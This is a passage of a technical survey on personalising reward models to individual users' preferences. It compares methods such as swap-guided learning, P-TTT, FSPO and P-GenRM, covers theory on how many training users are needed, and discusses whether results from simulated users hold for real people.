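The simplest dataset has a single prompt, which asks for a description of a pet, and two types of user. Both types like birds most and rabbits least, but they disagree about cats and dogs. With Llama 3.2 3B, reversing the choices changed the sign of the average position, and the method's accuracy on the dataset was 99.7%. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, reversing the choices did not move the average position, and accuracy was 75.3%.

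This failure is called posterior collapse. Early in training, the encoder's positions are unreliable, and a powerful reward model can learn to predict preferences without them. Distinguishing between users then doesn't improve the predictions, but any position that departs from the fixed distribution still increases the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The encoder minimises the penalty by giving every user that same distribution.

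Kim and Kim's remedy trains the encoder on each user together with the reversed version of that user. If the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and log-variances $\ell$, they add the loss

$$\frac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\frac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the relative weight of the second term. The first term is zero when the two means point in opposite directions, and the second is zero when the log-variances point in the same direction. A further network turns this simple distribution into a more flexible one. It handles the part of the encoder's output that changes sign under reversal separately from the part that stays the same. The reward model also learns how much weight to give each user's position.

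On UF-P-4, variational preference learning collapsed at every penalty strength that Kim and Kim tried, while their method never did. Their method raised accuracy from 57.0% to 61.6% with the 3B model and from 57.1% to 62.2% with the 8B model. On their version of UF-P-2, it beat the unpersonalised baseline by only about one point. Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee better predictions. With the 3B model on UF-P-2, 88% of the numbers in variational preference learning's positions varied between users, yet its accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for the baseline.

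The remedy also assumes that every user has a meaningful opposite. In the pet dataset, a fully reversed user would like rabbits most and birds least, which matches neither type of user. Because the training loss rewards the encoder for reacting to reversal, a change in position is no longer independent evidence that the model has understood a preference. Accuracy on new comparisons is better evidence.

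### Writing the choices into the weights

Wang and colleagues' own remedy, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), uses the labels to change some of the model's weights before it scores an answer. For each new user it works as follows:

1. Run both answers in a context pair through the model, and record the internal activations at the last token of each. Call these vectors $k^+$ for the chosen answer and $k^-$ for the rejected one.
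2. Take a direction $v$ that the model associates with high reward. The method computes it from the weights of the layer that outputs the reward.
3. Update a weight matrix $W$ in selected layers, with step size $\eta$:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^{\top}.$$

4. Repeat for the other context pairs, remove them all from the prompt, and score the target answers with the updated weights.

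For an answer with activations $k$, the update adds the following to the layer's output:

$$\eta\, v \sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-)\cdot k.$$

The sum is positive if the answer resembles the user's chosen answers more than the rejected ones. A positive sum moves the output in the direction of high reward, which raises the answer's score. Reversing the labels swaps $k^+$ and $k^-$ in every pair, which flips the sign of the sum. An answer that had gained reward then loses the same amount.

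Reversing the preference labels reverses the update's effect on the reward gap between the target answers, but it doesn't always flip the prediction. Let $M_0$ be the gap before the update, and $\Delta$ the change the update makes with the original labels. The gap is then $M_0+\Delta$ with the original labels and $M_0-\Delta$ with reversed ones. These have opposite signs only if $\Delta$ is larger in size than $M_0$. If $M_0$ is 0.3 and $\Delta$ is 0.5, the gap goes from 0.8 to −0.2 and the prediction flips. If $\Delta$ is 0.2, the gap goes from 0.5 to 0.1 and the prediction stays the same. Wang and colleagues prove that the effect reverses exactly only for a single block of the network, whereas the real method updates several. They measured an average flip rate of 77.81%.

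The subtraction also makes it harder for the model to use the question's topic as a shortcut. Both answers in a pair follow the same question, so the topic's contributions to $k^+$ and $k^-$ tend to cancel.

These are the test accuracies with Qwen2.5-0.5B. PLUS, one of the methods compared, trains a model to summarise the user's choices in words.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
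| Unpersonalised baseline | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Context pairs in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| PLUS | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Group preference optimization | 50.5% | 55.4% | 50.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| Meta reward modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

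With Llama 3.2 1B, P-TTT scored 74.5%, 64.6% and 62.5%. Meta reward modeling is the only other method that scored well above 50% on UF-P-2. It also adapts by adding up differences between chosen and rejected answers, but it uses a few shared reward functions instead of the thousands of internal activations that P-TTT uses.

Changing weights works only with an objective that uses the labels. When Wang and colleagues replaced only P-TTT's objective with one designed for predicting text, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.1%. Updating the weights at every token, instead of once per pair, gave 59.5%.

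P-TTT still gets a quarter of the UF-P-2 comparisons wrong. Some of these errors may come from misidentifying the user's type and others from misjudging which answer is more honest or more helpful. The results also provide little evidence about new users, because only the PersonalLLM test includes any, and its figure pools them with the training users.

### Do larger models read the labels?

Wang and colleagues' base models have only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so larger models may do better. Size can't be the whole explanation, because models not much larger learned reversed labels in the classification experiments. However, those tasks are simpler than reward modeling, where each context pair contains two full answers and the model has to work out what distinguishes them.

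Jin, Li and colleagues ran the closest test on larger models in *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*. They compared candidate answers, any of which could be the best depending on the user's preferences, and changed the feedback history in the prompt. Off-the-shelf language models struggled both to score answers and to write them. Fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did better, and Jin and colleagues consider fine-tuning almost necessary for a model to use the feedback. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned their models, so fine-tuning doesn't always solve the problem, at least for small models trained on few users.

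Zollo and colleagues found that even an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without special training made some use of labels marking example answers as winning or losing. When the prompt contained answers that a PersonalLLM user had disliked, the model's own answers improved more if these examples were correctly labelled as losing than if they were labelled as winning. However, the model did best when shown only winning answers, so it gained more from examples to imitate than from contrasts between good and bad answers. Even mislabelled examples helped more than no examples, probably because stronger models had written all of them.

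The reviews experiment by Singh and colleagues provides indirect evidence that a trained 3-billion-parameter model follows the preferences in its context. The model reached win rates of 92.3% for users it was trained on and 84.6% for users with new combinations of tastes. If the requests for reviews did not reveal the users' tastes, a model that ignored the preference labels would have had to guess whether each user wanted, say, positive or negative reviews. It would have been wrong about half the time, so it could hardly have reached those win rates.

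Other results that seem to show adaptation are weaker evidence, because a model that ignores the preference labels could produce them. *APeB* (2026) tested whether three models could predict which product a shopper had bought. Another shopper's history barely helped, while the shopper's own history helped substantially. The models therefore needed information about the right person, but this could be the kinds of products that person looks at. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that, for models with at least 3 billion parameters, putting examples in the prompt worked better than using a personalised reward model to guide the writing. It scored answers by their overlap with text the user had written, and a model can increase that overlap by copying the user's style.

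Models follow a reversed preference much more readily when it is stated in words than when they have to infer it from pairs of answers. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the flip test, reversed the preferences in user profiles, and the response switched to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases. The study counted this as sycophancy because the questions called for a neutral answer, but it still shows that a model can follow a stated reversal.

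## When is adaptation to a new preference possible in principle?

A sentence can describe almost any preference, but a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so $N$ choices can tell apart at most $2^N$ users. Singh and colleagues would therefore need at least 11 choices from each of their 1,500 role-play personas to tell them all apart.

Real people slip, which lowers the limit. If a user follows her preference in 90% of choices, each choice carries at most

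$$1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

Eight choices can then separate about 19 kinds of user instead of 256, and the 1,500 personas would take about 20 choices instead of 11. Even these figures are reachable only if each pair divides the remaining candidates evenly, and a pair on which everyone agrees gives no information about the user.

A model can often predict a user's next choice with less information than it would need to identify her. If people differ only in whether they like short answers, one noiseless choice is enough for a population of any size. But the number of context pairs still limits how a model can adapt to new preferences. Eight fixed pairs allow only 256 patterns of choices, so the model can respond to a new user in at most 256 ways, all already determined by training.

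### Weighing up familiar types

The predictor with the lowest possible training loss treats every user as one of the types in the training data. It works out how probable each type $t$ is, given the context $C$, and averages the types' predictions:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid C) = \sum_t P(t \mid C)\,P_t(y_1 \succ y_2), \qquad P(t \mid C) \propto P(t)\prod_j P_t(y_j^+ \succ y_j^-).$$

Conditioning on context is Bayesian inference, with each user type's share of the training population as its prior probability. It is the best possible method for users from that population, but it can fail badly for anyone else.

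Suppose there are two equally common types of user. Type A prefers the short answer 90% of the time and type B 10% of the time, whatever the question. A new user wants short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones, and follows each preference 90% of the time. Her context contains four factual questions, and she picked the short answer each time. Each choice is nine times as likely from type A as from type B, so the odds for type A are $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1. The predictor therefore gives about a 90% chance that she will pick the short answer to a personal question, when the true chance is 10%.

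A more varied context doesn't help the predictor. If she answers two questions of each kind and always follows her preferences, she picks two short answers and two long ones, so the predictor gives 50% for every question, as it did without any context.

With a longer context, the predictor usually becomes confident again, but without justification. After ten questions of each kind, there is a 31% chance that her slips cancel out and leave the odds even. Otherwise, the odds are at least 81 to 1 in favour of one type, and which type depends only on whether she slipped more often on factual or on personal questions. Whichever type is favoured, the predictor is right about one kind of question and wrong about the other.

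Including even a few people like her in the training data would change this. Suppose they make up 1% of it, and types A and B share the rest equally. After two characteristic choices of each kind, the probability that she belongs to the rare type is 45%, and after four of each kind it is 98.5%. After four factual choices alone, type A would still be the most probable, because type A and the rare type make the same choices on factual questions. Adaptation therefore needs a prior that allows for her preference and a context that distinguishes it from more common ones.

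### How many training users are enough?

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011) worked out when training on some tasks prepares a learner for others. The learner is given $n$ tasks drawn from a distribution $Q$, with $m$ examples of each, and uses them to choose a hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$, the set of solutions it will consider for later tasks. For preferences, $\mathcal{H}$ could contain all weighted sums of a few shared reward functions.

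Let $\hat e(\mathcal{H})$ be the average error on the training examples when the learner uses the best solution in $\mathcal{H}$ for each task. Let $e_Q(\mathcal{H})$ be the average error of the best solutions on new tasks from $Q$. Baxter proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$e_Q(\mathcal{H}) \le \hat e(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon$$

for every $\mathcal{H}$ the learner might choose, provided that $m$ is large enough and

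$$n \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8\,\mathcal{C}}{\delta},\; \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

The capacity $\mathcal{C}$ measures how many meaningfully different hypothesis spaces the learner can choose from. The more there are, the more tasks the learner needs to rule out those that fit the training tasks only by chance.

The constants are far too large to guide practice. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires at least 6,400 users with at least 6,400 comparisons each, and the PRISM experiments had 1,287 people. The way the requirements scale is more useful. When a neural network learns features shared by $n$ tasks, each task needs on the order of $a + b/n$ examples, where $a$ is the number needed if the right features were already known and $b$ measures the complexity of the possible feature sets. With more training users, each one can supply fewer comparisons,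 down to the minimum $a$. How much sharing helps depends on how related the tasks are. According to *Learning Model Bias* (2019), learning $n$ tasks together can reduce the examples needed per task by anything from nothing to a factor of $n$.

Baxter's guarantee covers the average new task from the same population, and he points out that it doesn't rule out very bad performance on some tasks. But the share of tasks whose best error is at least $\gamma$ cannot exceed $e_Q(\mathcal{H})/\gamma$. If the average best error is 10%, up to 20% of users could have an error of 50%, which is no better than guessing. The theorem gives no limit for a preference type that never occurs under $Q$.

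The number of users is also a poor guide if they are all alike, so theorists add conditions on how users differ. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) uses a condition number, which is high when the differences between users' parameters lie mostly along a few directions and low when they are spread evenly. Suppose users' preferences for brevity have a variance of 1 and their preferences for sources have a variance of 0.01. The condition number is then 100, and the data contains far less evidence about how preferences for sources vary, however many users supply it. Training on more varied users prepares the model for a wider range of people, but those users gain less from sharing parameters.

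*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) proposes a condition called decision-relevant user diversity. In simulations with ten users who met this condition, the researchers expected a learner to make serious mistakes only while it was still learning the users' preferences. When they varied the number of users from 10 to 100, the losses shrank exponentially in every case as the data grew. However, the learner fitted a reward model to a fixed set of users, so these simulations are not evidence about people whose preferences were absent from the data.

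Stated context can also allow extrapolation to new users. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) describes a user by a list of $d_x$ numbers $x$, such as age and level of education, and an answer by $d_\phi$ features $\phi$. The reward is $x^\top\Theta\phi$, where the matrix $\Theta$ is the same for everyone. The paper assumes that $\Theta$ has low rank $k$, meaning that only $k$ combinations of user traits affect preferences. This reduces the number of parameters from $d_x d_\phi$ to about $(d_x+d_\phi)k$. With 100 user traits, 4,096 answer features and a rank of 5, the number falls from 409,600 to about 21,000.

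One of their motivating examples is a model that learns from college students and then serves preschool children. The formula gives a reward for a four-year-old even if nobody in the data is under 18. But that reward is right only if age has the same linear effect all the way down to four. The low-rank assumption reduces the data needed to estimate $\Theta$, but it isn't evidence that children's preferences follow the pattern found in students.

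### When transformers go beyond their training tasks

Trained models don't always reach the lowest possible training loss, and this can be an advantage for new users. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights, $w$. The transformer saw up to 16 example inputs $x$ with noisy outputs $y = w^\top x + \text{noise}$, and had to predict the output for each new input.

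The researchers drew a fixed number of training tasks from a normal distribution, then tested the transformer on new tasks from the same distribution. They compared it with two ideal predictors. The first, a Bayesian predictor, considers only the training tasks and weights them by how well they fit the examples, as in the calculation with types A and B. The second, ridge regression, estimates $w$ directly from the examples and is optimal when tasks can come from anywhere in the normal distribution.

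With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression, even though this raised its training loss. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more examples of the same tasks eventually made the transformer worse at new ones, while above it, more examples helped.

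By our calculation, with 64 training tasks, the one closest in direction to a new task is typically about 42 degrees away. With 32,768, it is about 16 degrees away. But the transformer trained on 32,768 tasks was not just picking a nearby one, because it clearly outperformed the Bayesian predictor on new tasks. It also outperformed a version of that predictor that spread each training task into a cloud of nearby tasks.

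The threshold rose only moderately with the number of weights, to roughly 32,768 tasks for 16 weights and 65,536 for 32. It was lower for a smaller transformer, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because a smaller network has less room to memorise. These numbers don't carry over to language models because, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't clear how to divide text into tasks, let alone count them.

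Later experiments found the same shift from memorising to generalising in other settings, and *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes it as very robust. But the new tasks in the 2023 experiment came from the same population as the training tasks, so they correspond to new users from the same population as the users in training.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on one region of a task space and tested them on the whole space. Each task was a vector of ten weights, and all the vectors had the same length, so the tasks lay on a sphere. The training region contained only tasks within a certain angle of one pole. When that angle was less than about 120 degrees, the transformers did well inside the region and worse outside it. When it was larger, they did well everywhere,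 including near the opposite pole. With noisy outputs, the transition came at about 135 degrees.

They also trained 480 models, varying the size of the region and the number of tasks. With too few tasks, the models failed even on new tasks inside the region. With many tasks from a small region, they generalised inside it but not outside. The models generalised to the whole sphere only when the region and the number of tasks were both large enough. A developer who recruits more users of the same kind may therefore improve results for new users of that kind but not for anyone else.

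The training region is larger than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a region that extends 120 degrees from the pole contains 94% of all directions, and one that extends 135 degrees contains more than 99%. In three dimensions, where the transition also came at about 120 degrees, the region contains 75%. The models did generalize to tasks far from any in training, but only after training on most of the space. Training users probably cover much less of the space of possible preferences, since almost nobody wants, for example, answers that are both rude and wrong.

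The experiment also never removed a dimension, since even a narrow region around the pole includes tasks that vary in all ten weights. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill and colleagues in which transformers failed on test tasks at right angles to the training tasks. This is closer to the case of the user who cares about sources when no training user did. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, 2026) measures diversity by how many separate directions the groups of training tasks add, and uses this to explain why models appear to generalise beyond their training distribution. On this account, users who each vary in only one or two traits could still prepare a model for new combinations, as long as together they cover all the traits involved.

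### Generalising before memorising

A model can also lose the ability to handle new tasks during training. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) trains a simpler type of model on only 16 regression tasks. The model first learned the average task, then learned a general method that nearly recovered new tasks, and finally memorised the training tasks, which pulled its estimates toward the nearest one. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), test loss rose during training when there were few training tasks and fell steadily when there were many.

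Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, explain this order for documents drawn from a fixed set of topics. A specialised predictor has to learn the word frequencies of every topic. It emerges only once the number of training tokens exceeds the number of parameters that describe the topics. A general predictor needs much less data, because it just counts what has occurred in the current document. After $t$ words from a vocabulary of $K$, it gives a word that has occurred $c$ times the probability

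$$\frac{c+1}{t+K}.$$

The same rule can serve the user who wants short factual answers and long personal ones. Suppose a predictor keeps separate counts of the two options, short and long, for each kind of question. The table compares its predictions with those of the predictor that considers only types A and B.

| Context | New question | Considers only types A and B | Keeps separate counts | True chance she picks short |
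|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 short factual choices | Factual | 89% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 short factual choices | Personal | 89% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 short factual and 2 long personal choices | Factual | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 short factual and 2 long personal choices | Personal | 50% | 25% | 10% |

The predictor that keeps counts does better for her in every row except the first. It would do worse for a type A user, because after two short factual choices it gives only a 50% chance that he wants a short personal answer, when the true chance is 90%. Goddard and colleagues measured the same trade-off. With few examples in the context, their specialised transformers beat ordinary least squares, a general method, on tasks from the training region.

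A developer who compares the two predictors on a random sample of held-out users will therefore tend to choose the specialised one, especially if each user supplies only a few choices. The developer needs preference types held out of training to decide when to stop training. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, the best stopping point for new tasks grew roughly as the square root of the number of training tasks, up to about 1,000 tasks.

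Counting also relies on an assumption, because someone had to decide to count factual and personal questions separately. If her preferences depended on how urgent the question was, those counts would mix urgent and non-urgent questions and mislead the predictor. Giving every question its own count would avoid this problem, but then no choice would help predict any other. A general predictor assumes less about people than a specialised one, but it must still assume something about which situations are alike.

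### Are either-or choices enough?

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei make the stronger claim that if the context contains only either-or choices, adaptation to unseen preferences is impossible "even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data".

In their setting, each user has a list of weights $\theta$. Let $\phi$ be the difference in features between two answers, and let $z$ be $+1$ if the user picks the second answer and $-1$ if she picks the first. The probability of the second answer is $\sigma(\phi^\top\theta)$. They analyse a transformer with one layer and a simplified form of attention, which predicts the user's choice on a new pair $\phi_q$ with probability

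$$\sigma\big(\hat\mu^\top U \phi_q\big), \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j\phi_j.$$

The vector $\hat\mu$ summarises the user's $M$ choices. The matrix $U$, which converts the summary into a prediction, is the only part that training adjusts, and it is the same for every user. As the number of choices grows, the summary approaches

$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh(\tfrac12\phi^\top\theta)\,\phi\big].$$

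The predicted probabilities are right for every user only if $U^\top\mu(\theta) = \theta$ for every $\theta$. But $\tanh$ flattens out, and a fixed matrix can't undo that for every user. Sun and colleagues prove that for some populations, the predicted probabilities remain wrong for some users even with unlimited data and perfect training.

Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. They use a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap $\Delta$, with random noise, until it reaches a boundary. The average choice and the average response time are then

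$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh(\Delta/2), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

A choice with a reward gap of 4 therefore takes about half as long on average as one with a gap of 1. Dividing the average choice by the average time cancels the $\tanh$, and the result is proportional to the reward gap. A fixed matrix can then recover $\theta$ for any user, even if no one like her was in the training data.

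They tested this on simulated users. The training users came from a mixture of two normal distributions, and the new type of user came from a third. They trained the simplified model and a small language model with the GPT-2 architecture and 124 million parameters.

| Context | Test users | Simplified model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Same distribution | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| Choices only | Different distribution | 78.3% | 69.4% |
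| Choices and response times | Same distribution | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| Choices and response times | Different distribution | 89.1% | 87.5% |

With choices alone, GPT-2's accuracy fell by 23.1 points on the new type. With response times, it fell by only 3.0 points, although accuracy on familiar users was slightly lower than with choices alone.

The experiment is good evidence that response times can help, but the theorem doesn't establish that choices are insufficient. We can check this with an argument that is our own and not the paper's. The summary $\mu(\theta)$ is the gradient of

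$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[2\log\cosh(\tfrac12\phi^\top\theta)\big], \qquad \nabla^2F(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sech}^2(\tfrac12\phi^\top\theta)\,\phi\phi^\top\big].$$

If the features have full rank, meaning that they vary in every direction, the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ is positive definite, so $F$ is strictly convex. A strictly convex function never has the same gradient at two different points, so two users with different weights always have different summaries. Unlimited choices therefore determine $\theta$ when the features have full rank, which Sun and colleagues assume in their analysis of training. Their proof shows only that a fixed matrix can't always decode the summary, and this limit doesn't apply to a network that can compute nonlinear functions.

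For example, suppose there is a single feature $\phi$ that is always $+1$ or $-1$, so that $\mu(\theta) = \tanh(\theta/2)$. Fitting the multiplier $U$ to users with $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = -1$ gives $U = 1/\tanh(0.5) \approx 2.16$. For a new user with $\theta = 4$, the model predicts that she will pick the answer with more of the feature 89% of the time, but she actually picks it 98% of the time. The model still identifies the answer she is more likely to pick in every pair. Her past choices contain enough information to correct the probability, because counting how often she picks that answer would give 98%.

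Sun and colleagues use the same one-feature case in their proof. Their model fails for a user who belongs to the training population, which includes every possible value of $\theta$, so their theorem is not specifically about new preferences. The theorem also doesn't explain the drop in accuracy in the table, since a model can misjudge how consistent a user is and still rank every pair of answers correctly. With several features, a fixed matrix can also get some rankings wrong, but GPT-2 is not restricted to a fixed matrix, and its accuracy fell further than the simplified model's.

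Specialisation seems a better explanation for GPT-2's drop. A model trained on two clusters of users can do well by working out which cluster a user belongs to, and a more flexible model can learn to do this more thoroughly. Goddard and colleagues also ran their experiment with binary labels instead of numerical outputs. With these labels, the transformers still generalised to the whole sphere once the training region extended to about 135 degrees. The labels had no noise, unlike human choices, but the result suggests that the range of training tasks matters more than the type of label. Training GPT-2 on choices from users spread across many directions would test this directly.

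Response times could still have helped by supplying more evidence. The simulated training users came from normal distributions, which make some preferences very unlikely but rule none out, so a sufficiently informative context can outweigh the prior. A quick choice suggests that two answers differ a lot in something the user cares about, and a slow one suggests that the user finds them about equally good. The method also averages the choices and times of several annotators who share the same weights. The averaged choices are informative even without the times, since seven votes out of ten indicate a weaker preference than ten out of ten. A fair comparison would therefore have to give the model without response times the same votes.

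The need for several annotators is hard to meet when a person's preference is new. The error bound that Sun and colleagues prove shrinks to zero only as the number of annotators of her type grows, along with the amounts of training and context data. If she is the only one of her type, she would have to answer the same questions repeatedly. Sun and colleagues' model also leaves out her reading speed, which affects response times for long answers.

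The test on real people used food choices from 42 participants. Each person made between 60 and 200 choices between pairs of foods, knowing that they would receive one food at random from the pair they chose. The researchers treated a small group of participants as the new type and trained GPT-2 on the others' choices.

| Context | Test users | 4 choices | 8 choices | 16 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
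| Choices only | Same distribution | 60.6% | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| Choices only | Held-out group | 58.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Choices and response times | Same distribution | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.0% |
| Choices and response times | Held-out group | 60.5% | 66.7% | 70.5% |

Even without response times, accuracy for the held-out group rose from 58.1% to 63.1% with more context, so choices alone were of some use. Response times added 2.4 points with four choices and 7.4 with sixteen. These people were new to the model, but the experiment did not establish that their preferences were also new. The model also received each participant's ratings of the foods as features, so it already had information about their tastes and only had to learn how they weighed a better food against a worse one.

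## Do results from simulated users hold for real people?

Most of the successes so far were with simulated users. Researchers use them because few datasets record many choices by each of many people, and collecting new ones is slow and expensive. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) add in *CUPID* that researchers can make sure a simulated user's past behaviour reveals the preference the model has to infer, whereas a real person's history may contain no clue to it.

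### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users are unusually consistent. When Singh and colleagues labelled their training and test data, they showed the labelling model each pair of answers in both orders and discarded the pair if the model's choice changed. This removes many close calls that real people would still have to make.

Simulated users also have few traits beyond their descriptions. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well descriptions predict real people's choices. They used PRISM, whose participants had described themselves and said how they wanted an AI to answer. OpenAI's o3 model predicted 62.4% of a sample of choices with no information about the person, 63.2% with the self-description and 64.2% with the instructions for the AI. It reached 66.2% when it also had a persona it had inferred itself and the person's ratings of how important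 qualities such as factuality and creativity were. For the five invented profiles of Pitis and colleagues, the true profile raised accuracy from 52.8% to 80.3%. Some of this larger gain comes from training, because Pitis and colleagues trained their model to use such profiles, but a simulated user's description also determines her choices, while a real person's doesn't.

The third difference is that experiments often use related models for several roles. In the role-play test by Singh and colleagues, GPT-4o helped write the personas and later judged the answers written for them. A model can do well on such a test by learning which answers GPT-4o would pick for a 53-year-old travel blogger. Singh and colleagues reply that GPT-4o picked a preference at random whenever a description was too vague, so the personas aren't limited to its stereotypes. The random choices make the personas' tastes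 more varied, but GPT-4o still judges which answer suits a given taste.

### A study with fifty people

Singh and colleagues tested their role-play model on 50 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research studies. For each of 20 questions, participants picked which of two answers they preferred. Each participant's choices on the first nine questions supplied the context pairs. For each of the other 11, one answer came from FSPO, which was given those choices, and the other from a baseline that was not.

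FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the original Llama model and 72.3% of those with a model fine-tuned to imitate varied answers from the same training data. The researchers randomised the order of the questions and answers. They also asked the original model to write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, as FSPO did, and matched the number of viewpoints in the two answers. Length and formatting therefore can't explain much of the result.

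FSPO's 68.2% win rate with real people might reflect better general quality rather than personalisation. With simulated users, FSPO beat the original model 82.6% of the time, but a baseline trained on preferences without any information about the user beat the same model 72.4% of the time. The human study didn't include that baseline. FSPO's win rate with real people is lower than the baseline's in simulation, although the two tests used different judges and formatting rules.

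A better control would show each participant an answer written for somebody else's choices. This would have taken little extra work, because the researchers had already prepared answers for every possible pattern of choices. The effect of personalisation would be how much more participants liked the answers written for their own choices. If they liked both equally, the win rate would reflect better answers in general.

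Singh and colleagues also overstate how certain the result is. Their binomial test, which treats every answer as independent, gave a chance of about six in a billion that FSPO would do this well if it were no better than the baseline. But one person's answers tend to be alike. Suppose three quarters of participants prefer FSPO's answer 80% of the time and the rest only 33% of the time. The average is still 68%, but the within-person correlation is 0.19, so the 550 answers give only as much information as about 190 independent ones, and the 95% margin of error would grow from 3.9 points to 6.6. Participants also shared questions, so one unusually good or bad answer could affect many comparisons at once.

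Even with the wider margin, the average win rate is well above 50%. The more serious problem is that the average would be the same if everybody preferred FSPO 68% of the time, but in this case a quarter of the participants would have been better off with the original model.

Singh and colleagues generated their personas from age, region and gender, and used the same three traits to choose questions for the participants. They describe the participants as evenly split by gender and continent, but elsewhere write that they did no filtering and that the sample had the same make-up as Prolific's users. Under either description, the participants were new people from demographic groups that the simulated users had already covered, which favored the model.

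Singh and colleagues also left value-laden topics out of their main experiments. They used requests such as podcast recommendations or weekend plans, where they considered amplifying a bias harmless. Success on these questions doesn't show that the model would adapt equally well to someone's moral or political views.

### Recorded choices in PRISM and Chatbot Arena

PRISM's participants discussed values and controversial subjects, which the FSPO study avoided. They scored replies from 1 to 100, and researchers turn these scores into pairs by treating the higher-scored reply as preferred.

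In a separate check on PRISM, Singh and colleagues compared the probabilities that FSPO gave to the preferred and rejected replies. FSPO favoured the preferred reply in 82.8% of pairs, compared with 61.7% for an unpersonalised model, and they describe this as generalising to a held-out user. This 21-point gain is far larger than others have found on PRISM. For unseen users, Cai and colleagues found a gain of 1.0 point over their unpersonalised baseline, and Lee and colleagues found a gain of 1.4.

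Overlap between the context and target pairs could explain part of this large gain. If a participant scored four replies to one prompt, those replies form six pairs. When the context shows that the participant preferred reply A to B and B to C, a model can infer that they preferred A to C without learning anything about their taste. FSPO's training procedure excludes the target pair from the context, but not necessarily other pairs containing the same replies. A test with context and target pairs from different conversations would show whether overlap contributed to the gain.

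Zhang and colleagues tested their reward model, P-GenRM, on data from 720 PRISM participants and 131 Chatbot Arena users. Earlier researchers had filtered the data to keep people and questions suited to personalisation. P-GenRM reads three of a user's past choices, writes a persona, draws up weighted criteria for the question at hand, and scores each answer against them. When one PRISM participant asked for music, it gave creativity and variety 20 points out of 100. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, it dropped both and gave 15 points to philosophical openness.

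The model first learned to imitate evaluations written by o3. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it with

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{process}} + R_{\text{outcome}},$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 if the user's preferred answer got the higher score and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{process}}$ is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation covered what the user had said they wanted, or a synthetic version of it. In a last stage, Zhang and colleagues trained on a growing share of difficult pairs.

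At test time, P-GenRM can also write several sets of criteria and average the resulting scores, then add the average score from the preferences of similar users:

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j^{\text{similar}}.$$

These are the accuracies with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the base:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama as judge, no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
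| Llama as judge, with past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Unpersonalised reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Group preference optimization | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| SynthesizeMe (reward model with a written persona) | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 own and 8 similar-user scores | 75.9% | 68.1% |

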